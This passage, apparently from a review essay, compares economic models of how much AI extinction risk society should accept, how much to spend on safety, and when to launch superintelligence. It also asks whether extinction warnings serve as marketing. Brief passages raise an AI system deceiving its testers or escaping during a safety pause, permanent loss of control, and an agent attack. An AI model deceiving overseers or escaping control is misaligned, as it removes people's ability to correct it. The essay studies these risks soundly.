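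If γ is 1 or lower, there is no ceiling, and society should accept any risk short of certain extinction for the sake of a singularity. Jones finds this "unappealing", which is one reason he pays more attention to higher values of γ.

But the ceiling may be too low. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society like the Golden Horde, the Mongol kingdom, with horses as its only consumption good. Its economists would probably have found that each additional horse added less to life, and might have concluded that life could not get much better. They could not have measured the value of antibiotics or recorded music. If AI's new products raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the 7.1% cutoff would become about 19%. But we can't measure the value of products that don't exist yet, so the size of any increase is guesswork.

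Halving mortality changes the cutoffs much more than infinite wealth does. Jones's main case discounts future well-being by 1% a year for mortality and another 1% for impatience (after an adjustment for births). At this 2% rate, a constant level of well-being that continues forever is worth as much as 50 undiscounted years (1/0.02). Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5% and raises the value to 66.7 years. Society could then accept a 25% risk of losing everything and still expect 50 years' worth. This calculation, which assumes no gain in wealth from AI, accounts for most of the 29% and 26.5% cutoffs in the table.

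A year of life can only be so good, but the model sets no similar limit on how many years people can have. Jones says that mortality and extinction are "in the same units", and Markus' Academy describes the choice as "lives vs lives" rather than lives against consumption. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery rests on the same idea.

The surgery comparison works well for people who want to live longer themselves. It is less clear for a planner who adds up everyone's well-being, because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so longer lives mean a larger population. If births fell enough to keep the population the same size, the number of people enjoying life in any year would not change, so this planner would gain nothing from lower mortality. In Jones's second example, the same number of people are born every year and a doubled lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%, but the population also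 doubles. Whether to count those extra people is an ethical question, which Jones settles by assumption.

Giving more weight to the future makes this assumption even more important. Jones lowered his combined figure for impatience and births from 1% to −0.45%. With γ = 2, this reduced the cutoff for a singularity from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But when AI also halved mortality, the same change raised the cutoff from 30% to 91%. The future was now discounted at only 0.05% a year with AI, compared with 0.55% without it, which made it worth about eleven times as much. The model is too sensitive to mortality to guide anyone's decision, because a drop of half a percentage point can justify a 91% chance of extinction.

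### Where the assumptions are weakest

Jones says the yearly risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up", but he thinks both are well within the range of reasonable opinion. Yet when γ is 1, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and never to start it if the risk is 2%. If a planner with γ = 1 considers the two risks equally likely, the best plan is to run the AI for about seven and a half years, which is less than 1% better in expectation than never starting. Lashkari suggests that a planner might instead prepare for the worst plausible risk, and such a planner would not start the AI.

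The one-time cutoffs avoid the invented risks, but people still need an estimate of the real risk to compare with the cutoffs. Hubinger's estimate for the next decade, for example, was above 10%. With γ = 2, that is more than twice the 4.9% cutoff for fast growth, but it could be below the 29% cutoff for fast growth and longer lives. People who accept Hubinger's estimate could therefore disagree about whether the risk is worth taking, depending on whether they expect AI to lengthen lives.

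In the simple model, people also keep their 55-fold gain after they switch off the AI that produced it. A real economy of that size would probably still depend on AI, so the danger would continue. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of keeping a powerful model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. Jones's yearly risk combines the two and disappears when growth stops.

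In the model, a single planner decides for everyone, but no such planner exists. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to be made by a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk and who may feel that their rivals leave them no choice. Jones made a similar point to SIEPR about entrepreneurs. If γ is 1 for the people in charge and 2 for everyone else, the leaders will want to run the AI for 40 years, while the public will want to stop before the fifth year.

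People with different incomes would disagree too, even if they shared the same γ. With γ = 2, growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, a person who consumes twice the American average has a v of 13 and would refuse to start. Someone who consumes half the average has a v of 2.5 and would accept a risk of up to 4% a year. Jones infers that poor countries may be more willing than rich ones to gamble on AI. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) worries that such countries could undermine any restraint the United States showed.

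This prediction depends on the poor getting their share of the growth, which the model takes for granted. It also relies on the formula's values for people with low consumption, which are the hardest to believe. With γ = 2, v falls below zero for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, this means a large share of the world's population would be better off dead. Jones mentions that v should probably never be less than 1, since people would give up a year's consumption to be alive to consume at all. He chose the formula's constants to fit Americans with average incomes, and it is a poor guide to what people in the poorest countries would choose.

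The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same 10% risk either way. But after a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, the survivors can have children and rebuild, whereas extinction leaves nobody to do so. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models this difference. A selfish person discounts the future for the risks of her own death and of extinction. A family that replaces its dead with births can ignore individual deaths but must still discount fully for extinction. People who care about their descendants should therefore fear extinction more than Jones's model implies, and should accept less extinction risk in exchange for a longer life. Jones accepts that many people feel this way and that accounting for it would lower his cutoffs.

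Government spending seems to point in the other direction. Chevalier looked at American efforts to deflect asteroids, including a successful 2022 test on a harmless one. She generously put the cost at $3 billion and estimated that the efforts had cut the ten-year risk of a strike that wiped out the US population by about 1.2 in 100,000. For 340 million people, that is roughly $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the benchmark she takes from Jones's later work on safety spending. But this is weak evidence that people care less about extinction than about separate deaths. In a 2023 poll, 60% of Americans wanted asteroid defense to be a top priority for NASA, and Chevalier suggests that the public may have trouble judging tiny probabilities and that countries may rely on one another to pay.

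The models cover only death, although existential risk also includes a permanent loss of control. Life under an AI that people could never remove might still be better than death, which would raise the cutoff for acceptable risk, or it might be worse, which would lower it.

### Extensions and corrections

Without AI, the economy in Jones's simple model does not grow, which makes AI look better than it should. Tom Houlden corrected this in a post for effective altruists, also titled *‘The AI Dilemma’*. Houlden let consumption grow by 2% a year whenever AI was not running, and spread the risk over time instead of having it all arrive at the start. With γ close to 1, growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15, and the total risk fell from about 31% to 14%. (The 37 differs from Jones's 40 because Houlden used 1.01 for γ.) The best time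 is shorter because AI now adds 8 points of growth instead of 10, and because extinction destroys a future in which people would have become richer anyway. In most of the other cases, the change made little difference.

Houlden also added population growth. If AI makes the population grow by 0.5% a year while it runs, a yearly extinction risk of 1% counts as only 0.5%. If the population's yearly growth rate is at least as high as the yearly risk, society should never stop running the AI. This is the "same units" argument again, and it shows how much the answer can depend on whether we count extra people.

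Another of Houlden's extensions allows a pause, during which researchers make AI safer. With AI growth of 30% a year, a six-month pause that cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% usually did more harm than good, because it delayed the gains. In the best case it raised the value of the future by 3.27%. Houlden then calculated the ideal length of pause, and in his original table a pause was worthwhile only under fairly special conditions. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, which had returned solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best available. With the corrected code, some pause is best in further cases. He left the old table in the post, so readers who skip the note at the top will get too negative a view of pausing.

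In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), the LessWrong user harsimony objected that an AI able to double lifespans would surely also affect birth rates. In the modified model, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 52% when AI raised population growth from 1% to 2% a year. Even faster population growth would have pushed it past 100%, which is meaningless. To avoid this, harsimony gave less value to each additional person as the population grew. One version gave an acceptable risk of 36%, and a more cautious one gave 8%.

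The 36% figure depends on a mistake. To simplify the algebra, harsimony set today's population to 1 and valued population by its logarithm. The logarithm of 1 is zero, which is also the value assigned to extinction, so the model gives no value to the people alive today and counts only future growth. Adding a constant to everyone's utility is harmless in many economic problems, but it matters here because the value of extinction is fixed at zero. The 8% version uses the actual population, and its cutoff hardly changes with population growth.

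Growiec and Prettner reach by far the most cautious results. In their main case, γ is 1.5, people discount the future by 3% a year, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30%. Society should then accept a one-time extinction risk of no more than 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table and the later summary give 0.28%.) They also find that if AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, it would be worth having only if extinction was at least 196 years away. If the danger kept rising as people grew richer and nobody acted to reduce it, society should never build the AI.

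These figures are so low mainly because of how Growiec and Prettner measure the value of life. They set it at zero when a person has barely enough to survive and measure consumption as a multiple of that minimum, rather than fitting their model to the value of a statistical life, as Jones does. Their published cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum, roughly what it would be if a person could survive on a dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, people at that level have already reached 99.5% of the best possible life and have almost nothing to gain from AI. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model.

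If Growiec and Prettner had used Jones's value of 6 and kept all their other assumptions, the acceptable one-time risk would be about 16% instead of 0.28%, and the 196 years would fall to about 63. They describe their results as robust to a wide variety of parameters, but they varied only growth, patience and γ, and kept the same starting level of consumption. A 16% cutoff would still rule out AI for anyone who accepts the higher estimates of the risk, but it would not support their claim that society should refuse a risk of even 1%.

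## What changes when safety spending, delay and future people are counted

Besides running AI or switching it off, society can pay to make it safer, adopt it slowly, or build a powerful system and wait before using it. In many of the models below, some delay is better than an immediate launch or a permanent ban. Safety spending is easy to justify if the risk is around 10%, but the best-known argument for spending heavily on a 1% risk seems to depend on a mix-up of units.

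### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, took it for granted that people will develop AI and asked how much they should pay to make it less dangerous. In his model, each person has an income y, pays x towards safety and consumes the rest, c. The more everyone pays, the lower the chance δ that AI kills them all at the end of the period. People should keep paying until another dollar does as much good spent on safety as on consumption:

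u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the value of another dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(x) is the fall in risk that another dollar buys, and βV is the discounted value of the life that people stand to lose. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c × u′(c) gives

x/c = η × δ × L

Here L is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. In words, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the effectiveness of the spending times the risk times the value of remaining life.

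Jones's example uses cautious values. He assumes that the risk is 1% and that 1% more spending would cut it by 0.01% of its level. A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. The answer is therefore 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. During the pandemic, Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. The comparison makes spending large sums on AI safety seem less strange, but Jones concedes that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

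In a fuller model, he assumed that spending could remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that a sum equal to one year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The best policy in this baseline case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. He then ran 10 million simulations with varying inputs, including risks between 0% and 2%, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Spending nothing would also be best in the baseline case if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

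These percentages look far too high, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. By Jones's figures, removing all the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's income to each person, yet spending 15.8% a year for ten years would cost nearly 1.6 years' income. This mismatch arises because he measures the value of life against one year's consumption, while the spending lasts for ten years. If both cover ten years, it is best to spend nothing on a 1% risk in the baseline case. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, and 15.8% of GDP is the best amount at a risk of 10%. Spending nothing also becomes best in most of the simulations.

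With the same correction, the 1.8% becomes a total for the whole period, about $1,000 per American. For the country, that is $34 billion a year over ten years. Under the simple rule, some spending on a 1% risk is still justified because the rule assumes that the first dollars do by far the most good. In the full model, the first billion dollars does hardly more good than the hundredth billion. The simple rule is the better guide if researchers have cheap, useful projects waiting for money.

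There seems to be no sound recent estimate of world spending on AI safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risks of all kinds. They think the true effort was much larger, because many projects also serve other purposes and because regulation has costs that appear in no safety budget. Even so, $34 billion is 340 times Ord's figure. Growiec and Prettner also conclude that present efforts are insufficient. They are probably right, but Jones's answer depends on how much risk each dollar removes, which nobody has measured.

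### Slow adoption when harm cannot be undone

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied slow adoption of a promising technology as a way of giving up income for safety. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be seriously harmful, and some sectors that have adopted it will then not be able to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

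Waiting is useful because people learn whether the technology is harmful. In the main example, the initial chance that it is harmful is 20%, and any harm takes 20 years on average to appear. If no harm has appeared after 20 years, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A sector should switch to the technology once the extra output from using it for another year exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance that harm appears during the year, times the chance of being stuck with the technology, times the loss from being stuck. Sectors where the harm would be mildest should therefore switch first.

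If the possible harm is large, faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly. In the example, where harm costs between one and five times what a sector produces, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. This is because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because fast growth makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay costs little by comparison. If the harm is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt more quickly.

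The 60-year figure depends on the model's assumptions, so it should not be read as a forecast. The model only works if growth stays below the discount rate, here 4%, so it can't be used to assess growth of 10% or 30%. It also assumes a household that lives forever, and so leaves out people who would die waiting for a cure. Finally, it assumes that people learn about the harm equally fast however few sectors use the technology. If they learn mainly from using it, some early adoption may be worth the risk, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge.

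Gradual adoption limits the damage from AI only if the damage depends on how widely people use the technology. If a single laboratory's system could kill everyone, slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not prevent it. The argument is much stronger for harms such as disinformation or mass unemployment than for extinction.

It also explains why companies will tend to move too fast, since they ignore harm to other people. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the use of the technology, with higher rates in sectors where it could do more harm to others. A uniform tax would delay adoption but could not change which sectors adopt first, and the most harmful use may be among the most profitable, as with disinformation on social media. In that case, they recommend keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe.

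### Hurrying through a dangerous period

Waiting is much less attractive if the world is dangerous in the meantime. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from a case in which each level of technology carries its own yearly risk of catastrophe. If the risk is 0.5% a year and reaching a safe level of technology takes 40 years, the total risk is about 18%. If progress is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 20 years and the total risk is just under 10%. If progress stops before technology is safe, the yearly risk continues and catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

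This helps only if later technology is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it may be, because people value their lives more as they get richer and so will give up more for safety. Jones's earlier models have the same feature. Risk can then rise and later fall as an economy grows, as some economists think pollution does (a pattern called a Kuznets curve). In their model, this gives humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risk aversion coefficient is above 1. In an example with a coefficient of 1.5 and a risk today of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving is about 65%, and jumping ahead ten years raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

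That benefit is small and easily lost. The jump brings everything forward equally, including vaccines and other defenses, but a race to build AI might speed up only the dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this kind of acceleration reduces the chance of survival to zero.

The danger may also come from developing a new technology rather than from living with it. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, running the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. If running many at once is more dangerous, faster progress adds risk, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Building the first superintelligence looks like a danger of this kind. The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high".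 But a positive rate could still be well below today's, so the argument makes a stronger case against permanent stagnation than for a race.

Their hopeful case relies on a planner who chooses how much to spend on safety. A reader of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), an early draft, objected that rivalry can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they become. A commenter on the forum post *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* suggested that it might be better to stand still if the risk is low now and would have to climb to a very high peak before falling. If standing still carries a risk of 0.01% a year and crossing the peak carries a total risk of 20%, standing still is safer over 1,000 years, with a total risk just under 10%. Over 10,000 years its total risk is 63%, so the better choice depends on how far ahead we look.

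### What people alive now stand to gain

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery and counts the people who would die during a delay. It takes a person-affecting view, which counts effects on existing people but not the loss of people who might have existed.

In Bostrom's simplest calculation, the average person has 40 years left to live. He assumes that superintelligence would lower everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years (1/0.0007). If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

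(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33% (1 − 40/60).

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets researchers reduce the risk while everyone waits. A year's wait costs the average person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. It is worthwhile if the year's safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the chance of dying in the meantime and missing a launch that would have succeeded. The best delay is

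t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. The table applies the formula to a range of cases.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
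|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

In the 50% row, the longest wait comes at a moderate rate of safety progress. The wait is shorter when safety improves very slowly, because people die during the delay for little benefit, and when it improves very quickly, because the work is soon done. Even after the 9.4-year wait, the launch has a 19% chance of killing everyone.

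The best launch date also depends on how long a person has left to live. In the same case, an immediate launch would be best for someone with eight years left, while a delay of about 13 years would be best for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom notes that giving priority to people who are worse off, including the old and the sick, would usually favor an earlier launch.

In Bostrom's later models, the 9.4-year wait grows to about 11 years if people discount the future by 3% a year, because distant centuries count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the wait shrinks to just under 7 years. Bostrom then allows for people valuing the first extra century more than the tenth, which makes them more cautious. The adjustment is mild, though. With the figure he takes from health economics, a person would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double her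 remaining life, which many people would surely refuse.

The most useful addition is a pause between building a superintelligence and putting it to use. Until the system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once they can test it directly, Bostrom expects safety to improve very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is then often between a few months and a few years, and it is sometimes worth hurrying to build the system so that the pause can start sooner. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also run safety tests during the pause, they should launch early when the system keeps passing and wait longer when it keeps failing.

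This advice assumes that a dangerous system will stay under control while people study it. If it could deceive its testers or escape, the period of study would be the most dangerous stage. The pause also has to happen at the right moment, and Bostrom lists many ways it could go wrong. People who pause too early may be unwilling to pause again when it would help more. A ban might push the work into military programs or less careful countries, or become permanent. He finds it more attractive for the leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, although he thinks any lead is now only a few months. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

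### Objections to the surgery argument

Haggstrom, who wants most of humanity to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, is not satisfied by that disclaimer. He calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom say he is only working out what one ethical view implies, while the paper encourages readers to hurry. Haggstrom also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. He suspects that the average person, if asked what risk of extinction they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would think the question was crazy and would not accept even 1%.

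Critics who debated the paper with Bostrom online similarly argued that people alive today care about their children and humanity's future, so a calculation based on their own lifespans leaves out much of what they value. Bostrom replied that he does not regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that it makes sense to examine a complicated ethical question one part at a time. He also argued that governments do far more for their present citizens than for people in the distant future. He had planned a second analysis from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but left it out because the paper was already long.

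The reply defends the calculation well, but it is less convincing on the surgery comparison, which the paper's first sentence presents as a fact about superintelligence rather than the result of one ethical view. A small concession to the critics also changes the results considerably. One critic suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they would then wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

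Another objection is that the calculation uses averages. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years would count as an improvement on today. Few people would agree to such a launch, even if nobody knew who would survive.

Critics also complained that the paper gives too little attention to other ways of living longer, such as medical progress without superintelligence or freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom agreed that advances in either would justify waiting longer for superintelligence, but said progress against aging has been slow and hardly anyone signs up to be frozen. Some critics added that death is not the worst outcome, since a few people might use AI to rule everybody else forever. The basic calculation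 leaves out this possibility, and including it would lower the acceptable risk.

### Counting people who are not yet born

Jones tested a modest concern for the future by counting one later generation, equal in size to today's population, and valuing each new life at twice the remaining life of an average American, which triples what is at stake. In his baseline case, the best level of safety spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, and the average across his simulations rises from 8.1% to 18.4%. With the units corrected, the best spending on a 1% risk rises from nothing, when only people alive today are counted, to about 2.7% of GDP a year.

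In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, caring more about the future means using a lower discount rate. If we lower it from 4% to 3% in the slower-growing example, full adoption should take about 60 years instead of about 40. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument can favor faster progress instead. If stagnation is dangerous, people who care about distant generations have a strong reason to get through the dangerous period, though they also have more reason to pay for safety.

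Bostrom's timing changes the most. He describes a 2021 model by D. Binder that weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the other existential risks humanity faces while it waits. In this model, ordinary deaths don't affect the timing, because new people replace those who die. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as that year's safety work raises humanity's chance of survival by more than the other dangers lower it. The next table applies this approach to a 50% risk from AI, assuming that a successful launch would end the other dangers.

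| Yearly fall in the risk from AI | Best delay if other existential risks are 0.1% a year | Best delay if other existential risks are 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 years | 17 years |
| 1% | 170 years | 3 months |

For people alive now, Bostrom's basic formula gave a delay of 9.4 years in the first row and no delay in the second. Counting future people usually calls for a longer wait, and in one case the wait is 170 years, longer than anyone alive today will live. But if the world is already dangerous and safety research is making little progress, it is best to launch superintelligence after only three months, despite a 50% chance of extinction. A person who cares about the distant future would need a good estimate of how dangerous the world is without superintelligence to choose between these waits.

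## Whether extinction warnings sell AI or distract from other harms

Anyone deciding how much risk to accept needs an estimate of the risk, and several of the best-known estimates come from people who build and sell AI. Some critics call their warnings advertising, and others say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does. There is good evidence that many of the people giving these warnings believe them. But a sincere warning can still help a company, and nobody seems to have measured by how much. Experiments on public opinion give little support to the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from existing harm.

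### How a warning could sell a product

Critics who call extinction warnings advertising argue that when a company's own staff say its technology could end civilization, listeners conclude that it must be extremely powerful and therefore valuable. Investors then want a share, customers are afraid to go without it, and politicians want to consult its makers when they write the rules. The warnings can have this effect even if they are sincere, but any of these steps could fail.

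The idea that warnings about a technology can help sell it began as a criticism of tech critics. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology but calls it terrible instead of wonderful. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps offering investors. A critic who denounces Meta for controlling minds is telling advertisers that its product works. Joseph Bernstein made the same point about the claim that Facebook data had decided the Brexit vote.

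Vinsel discussed extinction in these terms on a Vice podcast, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. AI companies issue the alarming criticism themselves. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes the columnist Brian Merchant, who thought OpenAI had no reason to worry about scaring off customers because it was selling "fearsome power". The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna told KQED that AI's boosters and doomers are two sides of the same coin.

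The most careful version of the argument that extinction warnings sell AI appeared in October 2026, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026). When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the month before, he insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, did not accuse him of lying. Serazio wrote that AI's risks can be real and so can the rewards of a trillion-dollar share offering, so a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not".

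This version of the argument applies even to sincere speakers, so it depends on whether warnings bring in money. Serazio reasons that if AI can wipe out civilization, it can also answer emails. But a warning about misalignment means that the makers can't reliably get the system to do what they want, and customers don't want to hear that about software that will read their email. Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI also counts against his argument, because the themes he found were efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. If danger sold AI to the public, companies would presumably have used it in their commercials.

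Investors may react differently. Two days after Coxon's post, Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) reported several analysts' responses to it. Naveen Sarma of the ratings agency S&P said the end of civilization doesn't come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors were looking at revenue, though he thought a company about to pitch its shares would welcome the attention. The article adds that if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments will have to buy more of it to defend themselves, a source of demand that Serazio does not mention. But the investor Paul Kedrosky said some people feared that doom talk would prompt the White House to take a stake in the company, diluting everyone else's holding. These are a few people's impressions, and they disagree on whether a warning raises or lowers a company's value.

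Cal Newport makes a different complaint. According to Moneywise's *What’s ‘doom trolling’*, he coined the term "doom trolling" for companies that solemnly describe the harms their models will cause "while acting helpless" to prevent them. His objection to the helplessness could be right even if the warnings never made anyone money.

### Rules that burden smaller rivals

Fear of AI can also benefit a large company by leading to regulation that burdens smaller rivals more. Suppose every AI developer had to spend $20 million a year on safety tests. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion and 20% for one with sales of $100 million. *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (Ahmed, 2026) accuses AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation.

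The motive is plausible, but the effect depends on whom a rule covers. A license that every developer needed would protect the leaders. The outside evaluators in Dario Amodei's September plan would burden Anthropic and its largest competitors but not startups. His proposed limits on the speed of progress are easier to suspect, because a company in the lead benefits if everyone has to keep their place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. That position doesn't reveal the company's motive, because a company trying to preserve its lead would take it, and so would one that sincerely feared being overtaken by careless rivals.

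Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks AI companies warned of extinction because they wanted weaker rules. He argues that they responded to evidence of harm by pointing to a larger future harm, whereas tobacco firms had asked for more research. At the time, European politicians were negotiating a law on discrimination, deepfakes and other documented problems. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and praised the voluntary rules designed by American companies. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the law.

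The order of events is consistent with his account, but he gives no evidence that the warning changed her mind, and politicians have other reasons to regulate a growing industry lightly. His account also fits poorly with Ahmed's. Warnings might produce strict rules in one place and lax rules in another, but if critics treat both as proof of the industry's cunning, neither outcome could count against their claim.

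Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September antitrust suit over an alleged agreement among the four companies to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers. Competition law may therefore make it risky for companies to act on extinction warnings by slowing down together.

### Old warnings and people with nothing to sell

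Extinction warnings that predate AI products are good evidence of sincerity, because a salesman would have had no reason to give them. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) disputes the extinction argument but traces it to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, and then to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. *They really do think AI might kill everyone* (Goedecke) notes that AI researchers have been writing about the danger since the mid-2000s. Bill Joy's essay is older still. Sam Altman wrote his 2015 blog posts before OpenAI existed, though he was then running a startup accelerator and could have gained from excitement about AI.

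This history rules out the theory that companies invented the danger to sell chatbots. It doesn't explain why a company's employees repeat the warning weeks before a share sale, since people can have new reasons for repeating something they already believed.

Coxon's assurance that he wasn't marketing anything is weak evidence by itself, because a marketer would say the same. His resignation is stronger evidence, although people who leave a company may keep shares in it. Evan Hubinger kept his job at Anthropic and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", in a post that Newport reprinted with dismay. A public relations department probably wouldn't have approved that sentence. The clearest cases of warnings that aren't meant to sell AI come from people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have a book to sell but are trying to get the companies' main project,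 superintelligence, banned for everyone.

Goedecke also reports an argument that the warnings must be insincere because anyone who believed them would be bombing data centers instead of posting online. But people who hold frightening beliefs often behave normally. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% also thinks survival far more likely, and may think that violence is wrong or would achieve nothing. Kayser-Bril makes a better argument of this type, saying that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023, including Elon Musk, observed it. Their conduct could reflect either insincerity or a sincere belief in the race argument.

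### The lawsuit that quotes the warnings

A warning is more convincing when it hurts the speaker's own interests, provided the speaker could have foreseen that. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

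The plaintiffs rely on a California law against unfair business practices, and much of their evidence consists of statements by the defendants' own leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July attack by OpenAI's agents. It then quotes Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world, Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs add that the defendants are "not wrong". The plaintiffs are organizations with no AI to sell, and they are repeating the warnings to shut down the companies that sell it.

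They also quote Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", which could include a dictatorship or a terrible biological attack as well as extinction. But *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives 10% to 25% as Amodei's probability that AI destroys humanity, so it is worth checking what such a number refers to before comparing it with anyone else's.

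A company whose chief executive has said for years that its technology might kill everyone can hardly tell a court that it had no idea, so the warnings carry some legal risk. But Musk can't have been weighing the risk of this lawsuit when he spoke of demons in 2014, so we can learn little from the suit about his motives then. Meta is also a defendant, although none of its leaders signed the 2023 extinction statement. The plaintiffs had only a much milder remark from Zuckerberg about keeping humanity in control of superintelligence. Silence would not have kept a company out of court, so it is hard to tell how much legal risk the warnings added. Future warnings will be better evidence of motive, because every executive now knows that a lawyer may quote them.

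### What Anthropic told investors

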